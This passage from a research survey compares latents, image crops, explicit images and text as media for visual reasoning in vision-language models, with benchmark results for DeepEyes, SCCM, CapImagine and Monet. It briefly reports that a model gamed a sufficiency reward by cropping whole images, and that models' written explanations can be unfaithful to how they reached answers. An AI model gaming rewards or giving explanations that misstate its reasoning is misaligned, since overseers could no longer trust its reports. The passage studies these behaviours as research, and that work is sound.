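Wrong crops lowered accuracy on V* by 1.0 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner, but neither drop was statistically significant. Mistakes in the text lowered accuracy by 13.1 and 8.2 points. This result resembles what Luo and colleagues found for visual latents and has the same weakness, since the text after a crop may already describe what the crop showed.

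The crops were often poor evidence. When GPT-4o tried to answer from the crops alone, it succeeded on 59.4% of the V* cases for DeepEyes and 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner. Liu and colleagues blame the reward used in training, which encourages a model to include crops whether or not they show anything useful.

Their own training method, SCCM, adds such a check:

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, r_s\, r_m$$

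The first two terms reward a correct answer and the right format. The sufficiency reward $r_s$ is 1 if a separate judge model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The minimality reward $r_m$ is the average amount of cropped material across a group of responses, divided by the amount in this response. If the average is 400 image tokens and a response uses 200, its $r_m$ is 2. Without this term, the model learned to pass the sufficiency check by cropping very large areas, sometimes the whole image.

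SCCM raised the share of V* cases that GPT-4o could answer from the crops to 75.9%. Wrong crops now significantly lowered accuracy on V*, by 3.7 points, but the average effects on two versions of HR-Bench were smaller and not significant. GPT-4o's role here resembles that of CALR's frozen reader, which also has to answer from the intermediate steps alone. But CALR's main model learns through that reader, whereas SCCM rewards crops that would be enough for another model, and its own model can still answer from the original image. There was also no consistent link between the faithfulness of the crops and the accuracy of the answers.

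Making a step visible therefore doesn't show whether it affected the answer. An engineer can see exactly which part of the photo DeepEyes enlarged, but the model might have given the same answer without that crop.

### CapImagine: describing the picture in words

CapImagine, which Li and colleagues present in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning*, is the most direct comparison between latents and text. They started from Monet's 125,000 training examples and had a small vision-language model describe each helper image. For a crop, the model described what the enlarged region showed, and for an image with added marks or lines, it described what they revealed. The researchers replaced the helper images with these descriptions and smoothed the surrounding text. They then removed examples with wrong reasoning or unclear questions, which left 17,000.

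The paper's introduction reports that CapImagine beat Monet by 4.0 points on HR-Bench-8K and 4.9 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, but the scores in its results table imply leads of 2.7 and 7.9 points. CapImagine is ahead either way, and two control experiments help explain why.

| Model | V* | HR-Bench-4K | HR-Bench-8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 83.3% | 71.0% | 68.0% | 46.9% |
| Monet, trained on the 17,000 examples | 79.6% | 70.7% | 67.9% | – |
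| CapImagine without the descriptions | 82.7% | 74.1% | 69.8% | 53.5% |
| CapImagine | 85.9% | 74.1% | 70.7% | 54.8% |

Training Monet on the filtered examples didn't improve it, so better data alone doesn't explain CapImagine's lead. The descriptions don't explain most of the lead on HR-Bench and MME-RealWorld-Lite either. When the researchers replaced each description with a single placeholder token, accuracy on these tests fell by no more than 1.3 points. The descriptions seem to help more on V*, where accuracy fell by 3.2 points (six questions), and on two BLINK tasks, jigsaws and comparing views, where it fell by 5.4 and 6.7 points. The researchers also picked the best-performing checkpoint from CapImagine's training, which may have raised its scores slightly.

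CapImagine generates answers about as fast as Monet, so latents offered no clear speed advantage here. CapImagine is also nearly twice as fast as DeepEyes, which works with real crops. But DeepEyes did better on V* (90.0%) and both versions of HR-Bench, so seeing the enlarged region again seems to provide something that a description leaves out.

### What words leave out

A few words can record every move in a grid maze exactly, but they are much less suited to describing the outline of a coast, the angle of a chair or the precise distance between two boats. Putting steps into words seems to help with some visual problems and hinder others. In the Mull-Tokens study, training on text reasoning instead of direct answers lowered the score for judging relative depth from 87.1% to 74.2%, but raised the jigsaw score from 58.7% to 69.3%.

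*Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that its latent method beat a system that reasons in discrete tokens, and attributes this to visual detail that a fixed vocabulary can't express. The two systems may also differ in their training. But in the depth-map experiments in *Ablate-to-Validate*, discrete tokens helped Qwen more than continuous vectors did. Those tokens came from a codebook made for depth maps, so a limited vocabulary may be less of a problem when it suits the content.

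Text has a large influence on answers, partly because models tend to treat it as true. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) gave models information that contradicted their general knowledge. When asked to answer from that information, they succeeded 73.9% of the time if it came as a sentence and 45.7% if it came as an image. The sentence stated the fact outright, which made it easier to follow. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) found a smaller gap across ten models, which recovered the right answer in 78.7% of cases from a description of a scene and 69.5% from the picture. An intervention on text may therefore have a larger effect than one on pictures, even if both contain the same information.

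Written reasoning can be unfaithful too. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models' explanations didn't match how they had reached their answers. The results for DeepEyes also suggest that it doesn't always rely on its text. Its accuracy on V* fell by only 13 points when the text contained mistakes, so most of its correct answers stayed correct. Some of the mistakes may have been too minor to matter. Still, a reader who found a mistake couldn't assume it had affected the answer.

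### The four media side by side

| Medium | Accuracy | Cost | What a person can read | Does the content affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained latents | Ray and colleagues: 53.9% with Mull-Tokens, 50.9% with direct answers, 48.9% with text | 20 Mull-Tokens, compared with 200 to 500 tokens for typical written reasoning | Nothing directly | Very little in most tests by Viveiros and colleagues |
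| Decodable latents | CoVT: 3.4 points above a fine-tuned control on CV-Bench; Latent Sketchpad: little or no gain on mazes | Up to 20 latents in CoVT, about 256 per drawing in Latent Sketchpad; decoding is extra | Masks, depth maps, sketches or text | Strongly in the arithmetic system by Wei and colleagues; little sign of it in CoVT |
| Explicit images | *Sketch, Don't Paint*: 72.2% on mazes with pictures and 24.2% without; 58.1% and 64.9% on V* | 38 to 73 seconds per question for ThinkMorph | The picture the model receives | Depends on the task and the model |
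| Text | Li and colleagues: 85.9% on V* for CapImagine, 83.3% for Monet | 17 to 38 seconds per question for ThinkMorph; CapImagine is about as fast as Monet | Every written step | Often more than latents or crops, but not always |

The accuracy figures are comparable only within a cell, because they come from different tasks and base models, and some systems had much more training than others. The strongest evidence that decodable latents affect answers comes from arithmetic, where the latents stand for written solutions rather than pictures.

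Scores from different papers can be misleading to compare even when the model and benchmark names match. The original Qwen2.5-VL scores 76.4% on V* in the CoVT paper, 77.4% in *UniVLR*, 78.5% in *Sketch-in-Latents* and 79.6% in the paper on CVRR. That 3.2-point spread is larger than CapImagine's lead over Monet on the same test.
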